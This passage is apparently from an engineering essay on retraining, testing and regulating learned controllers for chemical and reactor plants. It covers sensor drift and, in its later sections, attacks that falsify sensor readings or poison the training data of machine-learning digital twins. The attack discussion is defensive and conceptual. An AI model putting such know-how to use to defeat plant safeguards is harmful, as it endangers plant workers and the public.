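If the fitting software settles on the false pair, the new policy trains on a simulated column where moving the valve is useless. It is also penalised for large valve movements, so it learns to leave the valve alone. If the feed then rises by 2 cubic metres an hour, it adds a third of a point a minute to the level. The false simulator predicts that, with the valve still, the level will settle 3.3 points above target. This agrees with the record, because the old policy did hold the level there. On the real column, with the valve still, the level climbs 20 points an hour. The data have therefore led to the cause given in the invented HAZOP line, "the policy leaves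 both valves where they were".

Real records are rarely this bad. Noise, target changes and operators' interventions all move the valve in ways that the policy's rule doesn't predict, and each such movement helps to separate $a$ from $b$. A deliberate step test separates them faster. If an engineer opens the valve by 10 points while the level is at target, the real level drops half a point in the next minute, but the false simulator predicts no change. Step tests take time and disturb production, and Donepudi and colleagues count "extensive step testing" among the drawbacks of conventional advanced control, which they say takes seven to eight months to put in place. A service that works from process history instead saves much of that time, but the history must contain enough independent valve movements.

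The problem grows with each round of retraining. The first policy on a column usually learns from data recorded while people with different habits moved the valves. Later versions learn from data recorded while a policy moved them. The better that policy held the level, the less the new data contains about high and low levels.

A plant may have no records of operation near its limits. The Liaison Council expects reinforcement learning to need a simulator because measurements seldom cover conditions such as operation near the equipment's upper limit. It also asks engineers to verify the simulator fully, but they have the fewest measurements for doing this near those limits. Training makes this worse by favouring policies whose high scores come only from errors in the simulator.

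### Testing the new policy

Engineers can test a new policy against old records or on a simulator, and later on the plant itself with an operator approving each move. Replaying old records is easy and shows which valve positions the new policy would have chosen at any recorded minute, but the next level in the record resulted from positions that somebody else chose. A simulator test shows the effects of the new policy's own choices, but the policy with the useless valve passes if the test uses the simulator it trained on.

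Average scores can also hide a dangerous change. In another invented example, a test set holds 100,000 recorded minutes, 1% of them from start-up. A policy errs on a minute if its valve positions would take the level out of the 30–75% band within the hour. The old policy errs on 2% of all minutes and 1% of start-up minutes. The new one errs on 40% of start-up minutes and 0.6% of the rest, which lowers the overall error rate to about 1%.

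| Cases | Number | Old policy's errors | New policy's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 1,990 | 594 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2.0%) | 994 (1.0%) |

The overall error halves, so a release rule based only on the total accepts the new policy, although start-up errors have multiplied by forty. The new policy makes 1,396 fewer errors in ordinary running and 390 more during start-up, so it is worse overall if a start-up error does more than about 3.6 times the harm of an ordinary one. A factor of four is easy to believe, because during start-up the operators are already busy and the equipment is far from its normal temperature.

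Scoring start-up separately exposes the problem, but 1,000 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. At one case a minute, they cover about 17 hours, which may be a single start-up. The 40% would then describe only that start-up, and one in colder weather could go better or worse. The Liaison Council's requirements contain the same tension. One requires that no situation be missing from the data, and another requires that each situation appear as often as it does in operation. The council says the two need balancing, and for a test set the sensible balance is to add many more simulated or recorded start-ups and report their results separately. The council also tells engineers to decide and record, before validation begins, how they will deal with wrong behaviour. Otherwise a team that has just seen its average error halve may be tempted to dismiss the start-up result.

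A count of errors also doesn't show the order in which they occur. On the invented column, the level rises by a third of a percentage point for each minute that a policy misses a feed increase. A hundred such minutes scattered over a week do no harm, but a hundred in a row lift the level from 50% to 83%, past the alarm, and the error count is the same in both cases. Engineers need to compare the two versions in closed loop by running each against the same upsets and recording the highest level, the time outside the band and the number of trips. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 that measured a plant's closed-loop behaviour before and after a controller update found none.

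### Releasing it

Installing a retrained policy can also introduce faults. An engineer may load the right policy with the previous one's scaling constants, or leave out the limits that kept outputs within a safe range. The changeover can also upset the column. If the old policy holds the outlet valve at 40% and the new one would choose 55% for the same readings, the valve jumps 15 percentage points when the engineer switches, unless something limits its speed.

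Keeping the old policy ready to restore quickly is a good safeguard, but that policy may no longer fit the plant if the team also changed a valve, transmitter or tag during the same shutdown. Operators also need to know when the policy changes, because they judge it partly by whether its moves look familiar.

### The ENEOS Materials column

The best-documented learned controller on a working chemical plant runs a butadiene column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemicals company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business, which became ENEOS Materials. Nearly all public information about the controller comes from ENEOS Materials, from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, or from trade articles that relay their statements.

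Before the project, the column's conventional controllers could not cope with changes such as the weather, and operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. In August 2020 the two companies began the project with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. They used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, say the algorithm reached stable control in simulated processes after about 30 learning iterations. Needing so few trials makes each new version easy to produce, but it doesn't show how good the simulator is.

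Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated company account, describes three steps. The controller learned on a simulator, was refined with the plant's own data and knowledge while operators entered its suggestions by hand, and then took direct control. According to Control Global, engineers trained the model further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. The stage with operators in the loop lasted six months. The published accounts don't report how many suggestions the operators refused.

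The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the controller at the advisory stage. It was trained on data from the process simulator, and the test data were the previous year's records from the real column. Of the two safety requirements, one limits the outputs to the range that the equipment's safety specifications allow. The other is stable output under varied conditions, which the engineers would judge by the "prediction accuracy of operating parameters". That wording suggests that they would compare the outputs with the settings the operators had chosen. If so, the test would have penalised unfamiliar moves whether they were good or bad, and the plant's staff later reported that the controller sometimes made valve movements that people would never think of.

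The same summary covers another project, by the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks. Their system must output "this is an unknown field" when the plant moves outside the range it trained on, a requirement missing from the Yokkaichi entry. A controller with this feature could return control to operators during a start-up unlike any in its training data. The two projects are easy to confuse because both concern butadiene. Process Worldwide's *Autonomous Plant Operations is Now Possible with Artificial Intelligence* reports a two-day trial of the Preferred Networks system, which adjusted 12 valves.

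Direct control at Yokkaichi began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. Control Global quotes Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials as saying that the controller needed no manual takeover and made no off-specification product. Fixed rules limited what it could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control. Staff told Yokogawa that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not expected. The published accounts do not describe the state of the column at those moments, although those records would have been among the most informative from the test.

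Thirty-five days of one winter are a modest test of a controller, and the longer trial is stronger evidence. When Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, it reported almost a year of stable control through temperature changes of about 40°C and a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of routine use without model-related problems. This record is good evidence that the whole system, including its limits and interlocks, works in ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence of how the policy would behave without them, because the companies have not published how often a limit or an alarm intervened.

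### What the companies say about updates

The companies claim that the controller did not need retuning. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists among the benefits that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after plant modifications during a routine shutdown. A Yokogawa vice president, Hiroshi Tanoguchi, repeated the claim in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*. Donepudi and colleagues write that the model resumed after a shutdown without retraining, and present the reduced maintenance as a selling point. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor whom the announcement quotes in support, works at the institute that co-developed the algorithm, and no independent engineer has published a check of the claim.

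Yokogawa's undated account is hard to reconcile with this. In it, Yokogawa states that it modified the model using information on the model's behaviour and ENEOS Materials' data analyses, and that a new version, "with even higher stability", began operation in April 2022 after the scheduled shutdown. Both statements can be true. The first version may have been able to run the altered plant even if the engineers preferred a better one, or "the same model" may mean the same algorithm with new parameters. In either case, the almost year-long trial that led to adoption seems to be mostly evidence about the April 2022 version, while the 35-day run is evidence about its predecessor, so adding the two together would overstate the operating record of either version.

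The companies have published little about how they changed the model in 2022. They don't say which data they added, whether they refitted the simulator, what tests the new version passed, or whether it repeated the six months under operator review. Updates like this are normal engineering, and the plant's good record since then suggests that this one went well. But other engineers can learn almost nothing about updating safely from the most prominent learned controller in the chemical industry.

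The plant's staff told Yokogawa that the current model holds the level within 5% of its target, that they would like to reach about 2%, and that they were building a new model. If it failed, one of them said, they could "go right back to our current model". By then the controller had been running the column for some time, so recent records would come mostly from a narrow band of levels. A simulator refitted to those records may misjudge what the valves do outside that band unless the engineers also use older records or run tests, and the companies may well do both.

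The published hazard review predates all of this. The 2021 summary describes a system whose suggestions an operator checked, and the companies removed that check when direct control began in 2022. Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the team used the government's guidelines to verify the model and kept the existing interlocks, so a later assessment probably exists in company files. According to Yokogawa, Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project, and Masataka Masutani, the plant-side manager he approached, had served together on the committee that drew up those guidelines, so the guidelines are not entirely independent of the project. Few people know the subject well enough to write such rules, but an outside reviewer would have been a stronger check.

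### Whether a new version counts as a change

In the United States, many chemical plants must by law review changes before making them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule 29 CFR 1910.119 covers processes that hold more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals. According to Hansen and Gammel (2008), paragraph (l), on management of change, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train employees whose work the change affects before the altered process starts.

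The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The exemption plainly applies if a computer fails and a technician installs the same policy, with the same parameters, on an identical machine. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a retrained policy. Suppose the specification for the invented column's policy reads "hold the level at 50%, within 5 points on average". On a literal reading, any retrained version that meets this specification is a replacement in kind, and the version that errs in 40% of start-up cases could meet it and be installed without a review.

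That reading stretches the exemption too far. A pump's specification fixes its flow, pressure and materials, so two pumps that satisfy it will behave almost identically. A specification that gives only an average for the level doesn't determine which valve positions the policy will choose in an upset, and the hazard study depended on those. OSHA's non-mandatory appendix to the rule also lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, next to changes in alarms and interlocks. An engineer can foresee the effect of new constants in a PID controller, but nobody can foresee the effect of a policy's new parameters, though a supplier might argue that both changes only alter numbers and leave the program untouched. It is safer to treat a retrained policy on a covered process as a change, unless its specification is detailed enough to determine its behaviour in upsets, including start-up.

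OSHA does not appear to have published an interpretation on retrained models. The closest document found is *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from the agency's enforcement director on how paragraph (l) applies when changes in organisation or staffing could affect a covered process. It shows that the agency does not apply the paragraph only to physical equipment. However, according to the same page, OSHA's interpretation letters cannot create new obligations for employers, so it would be unwise to infer a duty for software by analogy with staffing.

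If each retraining needs weeks of paperwork for a full review, engineers will retrain less often, and an outdated policy can be as dangerous as a badly tested new one. Skipping the reviews is worse. OSHA requires companies to revalidate a covered plant's hazard analysis at least every five years, and a policy retrained monthly would go through about 60 versions in that time. Regulated laboratories face the same dilemma. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* lists retraining among the common triggers for a formal review, together with new data sources and a measured decline in performance. It also describes how the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree the scope of acceptable changes in advance. For the invented column, such a plan might allow retraining on new data without a full review if the inputs, output limits and alarm settings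 stay the same and the new version passes a fixed set of upsets and start-ups. Any other change would need a full review.

Such a plan must also specify who is responsible when the supplier retrains the model. Lab Manager notes that in laboratories the regulated organisation must revalidate the system even if the supplier chose the timing and content of the update. Process plants are also moving towards having customers build the model themselves. Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that "even non-AI experts" can create and install a control model with Yokogawa's service for simpler equipment, and that the customer is responsible for ensuring safety. The same engineer may then make the new version and decide whether it needs a review.

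Japan's Liaison Council guidelines leave this decision to other procedures. They cover the reliability of the model, and a footnote states that companies must still manage changes to facilities, systems and procedures. The guidelines also connect the model to the plant's hazard study, a link that the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists first among the points of the 2021 revision. A company may skip a new assessment of its safety systems if, for example, a HAZOP found that the machine-learning system neither causes a dangerous scenario nor helps one to spread. That finding depends on what the team assumed about the policy's behaviour. The invented column would not qualify for the exemption, because its HAZOP record names the policy as a cause of high level. Where a team did grant the exemption, retraining reopens the question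 of whether the finding holds. The engineer who approves the new model is best placed to notice this, but approves it on its average score.

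## Sensor drift, tested in simulation

Even if nobody retrains a policy, it can go wrong as its sensors age. Deposits build up in the pipe to a level transmitter, or years of heat alter its electronics, and the reading drifts. Hazard analyses list sudden failures, such as a lost signal, more often than drift. Software can handle a lost signal fairly well if it can detect the gap. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a learned simulator of a treatment plant that allows for missing data. The error in predicted ammonium grew by 2.2% when one sensor dropped out briefly and by 6.3% in the longest outage tested, with several sensors missing.

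A drifting transmitter keeps sending readings that rise and fall with the level, so it passes the checks for dead or frozen signals and no alarm sounds.

### Ten points in twenty weeks

Suppose the level transmitter on the invented column reads half a percentage point lower each week. After 20 weeks it reads 10 points too low, so a controller that holds the reading at 50% is holding the true level at 60%, and the operator's screen has shown 50% throughout.

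When the transmitter drifts, the true value at which any safeguard sharing it acts also shifts. The table includes the column's alarm and, for comparison, a trip that a designer might have set at 85% on the shared transmitter to avoid buying a separate sensor.

| Weeks since calibration | Reading | True level | Alarm set at 80% sounds at | Trip set at 85% acts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
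| 10 | 50% | 55% | 85% | 90% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 30 | 50% | 65% | 95% | 100% |

If the level climbs 20 points an hour, as in the HAZOP example, a newly calibrated trip at 85% acts 45 minutes before the level reaches the 100% mark, just below the lowest tray. After 20 weeks of drift it acts only 15 minutes before, and after 30 weeks the margin is gone. The column's actual trip has its own sensor and still acts at a true 90%, but by week 20 the alarm sounds at the same moment as that trip, so the operator no longer has the 30 minutes that the HAZOP record allowed for a response.

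Conventional controllers have the same fault. The integral term of a PID controller acts on the reading, so it passes the transmitter's whole error on to the column. Model predictive control applies its 75% limit to a level calculated from the same reading, and after 20 weeks it would let the true level reach 85%.

The requirement from the blocked-pipe scenario, to compare the level reading with the balance of flows in and out, doesn't help much either. A blocked pipe hides 2 cubic metres of extra liquid an hour, which the flowmeters show quickly. Drift of half a point a week corresponds to 0.05 cubic metres, while the column handles 3,360 cubic metres in that week at 20 cubic metres an hour. No plant flowmeter is accurate enough to detect the difference. An analyst who writes one requirement for "wrong level reading" may therefore cover the blockage and miss the drift.

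### What a learned policy adds

A PID controller on the level uses one measurement. The invented policy uses four, and drift in any of them can change where it puts the valves. Near the target it might behave roughly like this:

$$v = 2x + 3.3f$$

As in the simulator example, $x$ is the level above target (here as measured) and $v$ is the extra valve opening. The new term $f$ is the measured feed flow minus its normal value, in cubic metres an hour. The second coefficient suits the column well because one extra cubic metre an hour raises the level by a sixth of a point a minute, and opening the valve by 3.3 points lowers it at the same rate. The policy can therefore cancel a change in feed before the level moves.

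If the feed flowmeter drifts until it reads 2 cubic metres an hour too low, the policy closes the valve by 6.6 points although the real feed has not changed. The level rises until $2x$ reaches 6.6, which leaves it 3.3 points too high. The level transmitter correctly reads 53.3%, but the valve stays where it is because the feed and level terms cancel. An integral term would keep opening the valve until the error was gone, but a policy that uses only current measurements has none.

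*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) recommends adding an external integral term as a simple remedy for differences between the simulator and the device, which confines hot plasma with magnets. The term improved the learned controller in simulation. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) puts a PID controller inside the learned policy, which adjusts the controller's three constants as it runs. In a simulated reactor, this combined version followed a target concentration outside its training range, which the purely learned policy tracked poorly.

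Integral action can help or hurt when a sensor drifts, depending on the sensor. On the invented column, it would remove the 3.3-point offset caused by the flowmeter, but it would also guarantee that a 10-point error in the level transmitter became a 10-point error in the true level.

Drift can also take a policy outside its training data even when each reading looks normal. At a true level of 60%, the deeper liquid slightly raises the pressure at the bottom of the column, and with it the boiling temperature. If the drifted sensor reads 50%, the policy receives that level together with a temperature that went with 60% in training. It still returns two valve positions, but nobody has tested them for this combination.

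Most robustness tests of learned controllers use random noise, which, unlike sensor drift, averages out over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tested several controllers with a step disturbance and then with noise. After the disturbance, the best learned controller returned to within 2% of its target in about 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the conventional controller. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) adds noise to the measurements of a simulated polymerisation reactor to make the simulation more realistic. In *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026), a learned controller tracked better under noise than a PI controller (a PID without the derivative term), but settled further from its target than it had without noise.

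Researchers often use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, to compare methods of control and fault detection. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reproduces the plant's list of faults, in which the slow drift is in the reaction kinetics, not in a sensor. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) builds 13 scenarios on the same plant and states that it injects no sensor or actuator faults. A controller could do well in such tests and still have no protection against drift in an ageing transmitter.

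One proposed remedy is to give the policy a memory. *When Sensors Fail* criticises most policy designs for assuming complete and noise-free measurements, and adds models that infer missing information from past readings. This suits a sensor that has dropped out, but the sensor on the invented column drifts only 0.003 points in an hour, so the policy would need weeks of readings to detect the drift.

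### The Idaho reliability study

Another approach compares each new input with the training data. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) develop such a check, called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation), in Appendix C of *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory. They trace sensor drift through to a wrong output and add a safeguard, although the appendix is not a hazard study.

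The case is a simulation of EBR-II, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A neural network estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which instruments generally cannot measure. Its inputs are the total coolant flow and the temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core where hot coolant collects. The network is part of NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to the reactor's operators (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024, *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*). The network therefore informs control decisions but does not carry them out.

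In each simulated accident, one coolant pump slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. The network trained on 125 accidents. Shorthill and colleagues then tested it on three sets of 255 accidents, one similar to the training data, one with hotter fuel and one with colder fuel. The network makes 2,000 predictions during each 200-second accident, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 10°C of the simulated fuel temperature.

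DARE treats the two inputs and the prediction as one point and measures how close it lies to points in the training data:

$$K = e^{-2D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(x'_i - x_i)^2}{\beta_i}}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\ell_i^2}{(\ln 0.2)^2}$$

Here $x'$ is the new point, $x$ is a training point, and $\ell_i$ is an "interpolation length" the user chooses for each quantity. The score is the average of $K$ over nearby training points, multiplied by the network's accuracy in training. Shorthill and colleagues used three nearby points and set the accuracy to one. A score below 0.5 leads to rejection. With a length of 20°C, a point that differs from its neighbours only in plenum temperature scores below 0.5 once the difference exceeds about 4.3°C.

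In the drift tests, the plenum reading drifted upward by 0.1°C a second, or about 20°C over a full accident. During steady operation, DARE rejected every prediction that drift had thrown off by more than 10°C. In the accident, 1,310 of the 2,001 predictions were wrong, and DARE rejected them all. It also rejected 376 of the 691 correct ones, or 54%.

Accepting no wrong predictions is a good result, but the number of rejections makes it hard to find a drifting sensor. With healthy sensors, DARE rejected 11% of correct predictions in accidents similar to the training data and 46% in the colder ones. The reported figure for the hotter set is 68%, but two of the appendix's tables are inconsistent about whether that set contains any wrong predictions. If it contains the 108,590 that one of them lists, the figure drops to about 60%. The 54% found under drift lies between the figures for the colder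 and hotter accidents with healthy sensors, so a burst of rejections could mean either a bad thermometer or an unfamiliar accident, and operators would respond to these very differently.

In the version of NAMAC that Wang and colleagues analyse, a separate data-coverage check, based on the network's own uncertainty, triggers a reactor shutdown if the inputs fall outside what the network learned. If a check as strict as DARE were used this way, it could also shut down a healthy reactor just because the reactor was in an unusual state.

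Shorthill and colleagues assume that only one input drifts at a time. They call the 0.5 threshold arbitrary and leave the choice of a better one to each application. They tuned the interpolation lengths until no wrong prediction on the training data got through, but about 500 wrong predictions got through on new accidents. They also warn that DARE would hold back models with built-in physical equations, which may be right well beyond their training data. On the laboratory's software page, *DARE*, Chen and Bao describe the tool as still in its alpha phase and tested on only two types of neural network.

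The drift of 0.1°C a second, or 360°C an hour, is far faster than an ageing thermometer would produce, but its speed matters less than its direction. DARE scores each point separately, so in steady running a 20°C error would get the same score whether it took 200 seconds or 20 weeks to develop. A reading that is too high makes the fuel look hotter than it is, so the resulting mistake is cautious. The study doesn't test a falling reading, which would hide overheated fuel.

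DARE has a more serious limit in process control, where a controller can hide a drifting sensor by holding its reading at a target. In the EBR-II case, no controller does this for the plenum temperature, so the faulty reading moves away from the training data and DARE detects it. On the invented column, the policy holds the faulty level reading at 50%, where the training data are densest, so DARE would score it as familiar in both week 1 and week 30. Only the slight mismatch with temperature could reveal the drift, and with an interpolation length of 20°C it almost certainly would not. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes similar masking of faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant, where the controllers keep selected variables near their targets and the evidence appears in how inputs and outputs move together.

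### Biased sensors in simulated control loops

Two recent simulations put sensor errors into a control loop. Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, simulated automatic irrigation over nine years of hourly weather from Arequipa, Peru. The task resembles level control because the policy must keep soil moisture near a target of 0.6, choosing each hour between no water, a short pulse and a long one. The policy's moisture reading drifted upwards by 0.001 a day. A comparison policy received the same reading and a value from a simulated model of the soil. Neither policy changed after training.

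Both policies performed well for about 500 days. The score of the policy that relied on the sensor alone then fell sharply, and was near zero by about day 1,000. Its sensor readings made the soil appear wet enough, so the policy had almost stopped watering. Over the nine years, its typical error was 0.476, compared with 0.224 for the comparison policy, and it used 156 units of water, compared with 716.

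The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to real equipment. At the stated rate, the reading is 0.5 too high by day 500, or 25 times the standard deviation of the sensor noise, so it is odd that Monroy and colleagues attribute the early success to drift too small to stand out from noise. By the end, the reading is about 3.3 too high. If 1 means saturated soil, a simple range check would have caught the fault years earlier. As they acknowledge, the soil model was also perfect by design, so the comparison policy had the true moisture at every step. They didn't include a conventional controller, and a rule to water the soil whenever the reading fell below 0.6 would also have let it dry out.

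*Fault-Aware Hybrid MPC–Reinforcement Learning Framework for Adaptive Sensor Bias Handling* (Amna, Zeeshan and Raheel, 2026) simulates an industrial furnace whose sensor reads 5 units too high or too low from the start. A learned supervisor switches between three predictive controllers with cautious, normal and aggressive settings. With a constant target temperature, training succeeded after 57 episodes when the sensor read low and after 77 when it read correctly. With changing targets, training had not converged after 120 episodes.

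The fault detector raises a flag when the reading differs from the true furnace temperature by more than 2 units. The true temperature isn't available in a real plant, and if it were, the controller could use it instead of the reading. None of the three settings subtracts the sensor's bias either, so an aggressive controller that relies on a wrong reading reaches the wrong temperature sooner.

### Thresholds and false alarms

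On a real column, the independent reference has to be a second transmitter, a gauge that someone reads on plant rounds, or a calibration. Each differs slightly from the main transmitter even when nothing is wrong, so engineers need a threshold for raising an alarm. Amna and colleagues found that thresholds below 2 units caused occasional false alarms, while higher thresholds delayed detection or missed smaller errors.

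For slow drift, a higher alarm threshold greatly reduces false alarms, and the delay in detection does fairly little harm. Suppose engineers compare the column's two level sensors once a day, using daily averages, and that on a healthy plant the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of half a point. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1 point gives a false alarm about every three weeks, and operators would soon ignore it. A threshold of 2 points gives one about every 43 years. Drift of half a point a week would reach 2 points after four weeks, when the true level would be only 52%.

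Without a second level sensor, engineers have to look for changes in the pattern of the remaining measurements, which is much harder. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated small temperature changes in the Tennessee Eastman plant's cooling water and one of its feeds. Monitoring based on principal component analysis, a standard technique that combines many correlated measurements into a few, detected none of them. Methods that allowed for curved relationships between the measurements did. These faults were in the process, so the result is little direct evidence about sensors, but a sensor that drifts slightly would have a similarly faint effect on the measurements.

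Faults are also rare, so most alarms can be false even with a good detector. *Wastewater treatment monitoring* (2025) treats having far more normal data than faulty data as one of the main difficulties in detecting sensor faults in treatment plants. Suppose a transmitter is badly off on 1 day in 100, and a detector catches 95% of the bad days but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Over 10,000 days it would flag 95 bad days and 495 good ones, so only about 16% of its alarms would be genuine. A technician who finds nothing wrong after about five in every six alarms may stop checking them.

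### Retraining on drifted records

Drift becomes harder to find once a drifted record enters the training-data pipeline. If the level sensor reads 50% when the column is really at 60%, engineers who score a policy from plant records will give it the high score meant for 50%, and tests on the same records will approve the next version too. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) points out that adding a fixed amount to every reward does not change the ranking of good and bad actions. A fixed error in the level reading, however, changes which true level earns the highest reward.

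Some designs learn directly from the running plant. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a mathematical model of a reactor, then fine-tunes it on measurements, actions and rewards recorded from the process to correct errors in the model. If a thermometer has drifted, the fine-tuning can't distinguish its error from an error in the model, so it corrects for both. Such data can mislead the training even when the sensors are accurate. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) describes how a network trained on records from a running control loop can learn to reproduce the process noise along with the plant's real behaviour.

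Retraining can also disable a distance check such as DARE. Suppose a thermometer at the bottom of the column drifts by 0.5°C a week, and the check rejects any reading more than 4°C from the training data. If the training data never change, the check starts rejecting readings after eight weeks. If engineers retrain every four weeks and add the latest records, each new reading stays within about 2°C of the newest training data. After a year the thermometer is 26°C off and the check has never rejected a reading.

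The error may then surface when somebody repairs the thermometer. The repaired instrument's readings differ by 26°C from those the current policy learned from, which could upset the policy much as repairing the outlet valve upset one trained while the valve was sticking. Recalibrating the level transmitter after 20 weeks would have a similar but milder effect. The reading would jump from 50% to 60% within a minute while the flows stayed constant, which is unlikely to have happened in training. A PID controller with $K_p = 2$ would immediately open the valve by 20 points, so with either a PID controller or a learned policy, operators need to take over during the work or introduce the correction gradually.

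Engineers can also correct the stored readings, provided the technician records the transmitter's error before recalibrating it. If the transmitter was accurate in week 0 and read 10 points low in week 20, they can add half a point to each reading for every week since week 0 before training on the data. This assumes that the drift was steady, which two calibrations cannot confirm, so a third in week 10 would be worthwhile for any instrument whose data will train a policy.

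## Manipulated sensor inputs, tested on laboratory replicas

Calibration reveals drift because a technician compares the transmitter's reading with the true level. It doesn't reveal an intruder who changes the reading between the transmitter and the policy, because the transmitter itself still works correctly. Drift also tends to affect one instrument at a time, and whether it matters on a particular day is a matter of chance. An intruder can choose the day, change several readings so that they agree with one another, and mislead the policy, the operator's screen and the alarm at once.

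### The invented column with false readings

Suppose the feed to the column rises by 2 cubic metres an hour, as in the HAZOP example, while an intruder holds the reported level at 50% and the reported feed flow at its usual value. The true level climbs unnoticed, as it did with the blocked pipe. Comparing the level with the flows in and out would have exposed the blockage, but it would miss this attack because the reported feed flow is false too. A check on distance from the training data would also miss it, since the false readings match normal operation.

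The column is less protected against low level than high level, because it has no low-level trip. If the false reading shows a steady 60%, the policy opens the outlet valve by about 20 points. Ignoring the effect of the steam valve, the true level then falls by about a point a minute, and the bottom of the column runs empty in 50 minutes. The only level alarm is for high level, so it doesn't sound. A good operator might notice that the reading hasn't moved even though the valve is well open.

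| Safeguard | Blocked pipe | Ten points of drift | Deliberate falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 80%, on the policy's transmitter | Silent | Sounds at a true 90% | Silent |
| Comparison of the level with the flows in and out | Shows the fault | Misses it | Misses it if the flows are false too |
| Trip at 90%, with its own sensor | Acts | Acts | Acts if the intruder can't reach it |
| Separate gauge beside the column | Shows the fault | Shows the fault | Shows the fault if someone goes to look |

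In the HAZOP example, multiplying the operator's failure rate by the trip's gave one flood in about a thousand years. Both rates cover only accidental failures. Random equipment faults make the trip fail one time in a hundred, but an intruder could wait until technicians have bypassed it for testing. Suppose, for illustration, that someone falsifies the readings once in 200 years and can also deceive the trip in half of those cases. These attacks alone would flood the column about once in 400 years, more often than all the accidental failures in the thousand-year figure. The 1 in 200 has no evidence behind it, and real analysts have little better, which is one reason they often rate the likelihood of an intrusion as low, medium or high instead.

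Making the trip independent of the policy therefore takes more than a separate sensor. If their signals cross the same network, or engineers configure both from one workstation, one intruder may be able to reach both. This worry is realistic, since investigators found the Triton malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. A standard STPA diagram doesn't show who else can write to a channel, though security extensions of the method try to address this.

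### The Georgia Tech and Idaho assessment

The most detailed published test of false data in machine-learning reactor control comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Idaho National Laboratory. Yockey's (2023) Georgia Tech thesis, *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems*, used two test beds. One was entirely virtual and ran Asherah, a reactor simulator from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other connected a commercial simulator of a pressurised-water reactor to a real programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs control logic in many plants. The journal article *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* presents the results from the second test bed, as does the laboratory's final report on the project, *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming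 Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023).

The assessment concerns advanced reactors, but it simulates a conventional plant because Spirito and Lamb found no detailed simulations of the control systems of advanced designs. The machine-learning part consists of "digital twins", models that mirror equipment using its live data. One monitors 70 plant variables for signs of a malfunction. Another determines whether the first of the plant's steam generators is running steadily, and a third forecasts that generator's water flows and levels. The design also included a model to choose control actions, but the researchers left it out because they judged that the actions could be inferred from the other models' outputs. The measurements therefore show how far false data distorted the models' outputs, and Spirito and Lamb reasoned from there about how a misled system would affect the reactor.

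The researchers built each of the three models twice, once with settings tuned by hand and once with software that searched for good settings. They attacked each version through its training data, its live readings and the stored model itself, for a total of 18 attacks. They made the strong assumption that the intruder is a third party with physical access to the internal network during a maintenance shutdown and a thorough knowledge of how the system is built. *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning* (Yockey, 2023), a set of slides from May 2023, describes the reactor as having no connection to unsecured networks, so an outsider could not attempt any of these attacks remotely.

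In the training-data attack, the stored records showed the steam generator's feedwater flow permanently at its maximum. Both versions then trained on those records. Spirito and Lamb give the forecasters' average errors without a unit, so only the ratios between them are informative.

| Forecaster | Reactor power | Error with true records | Error with false records |
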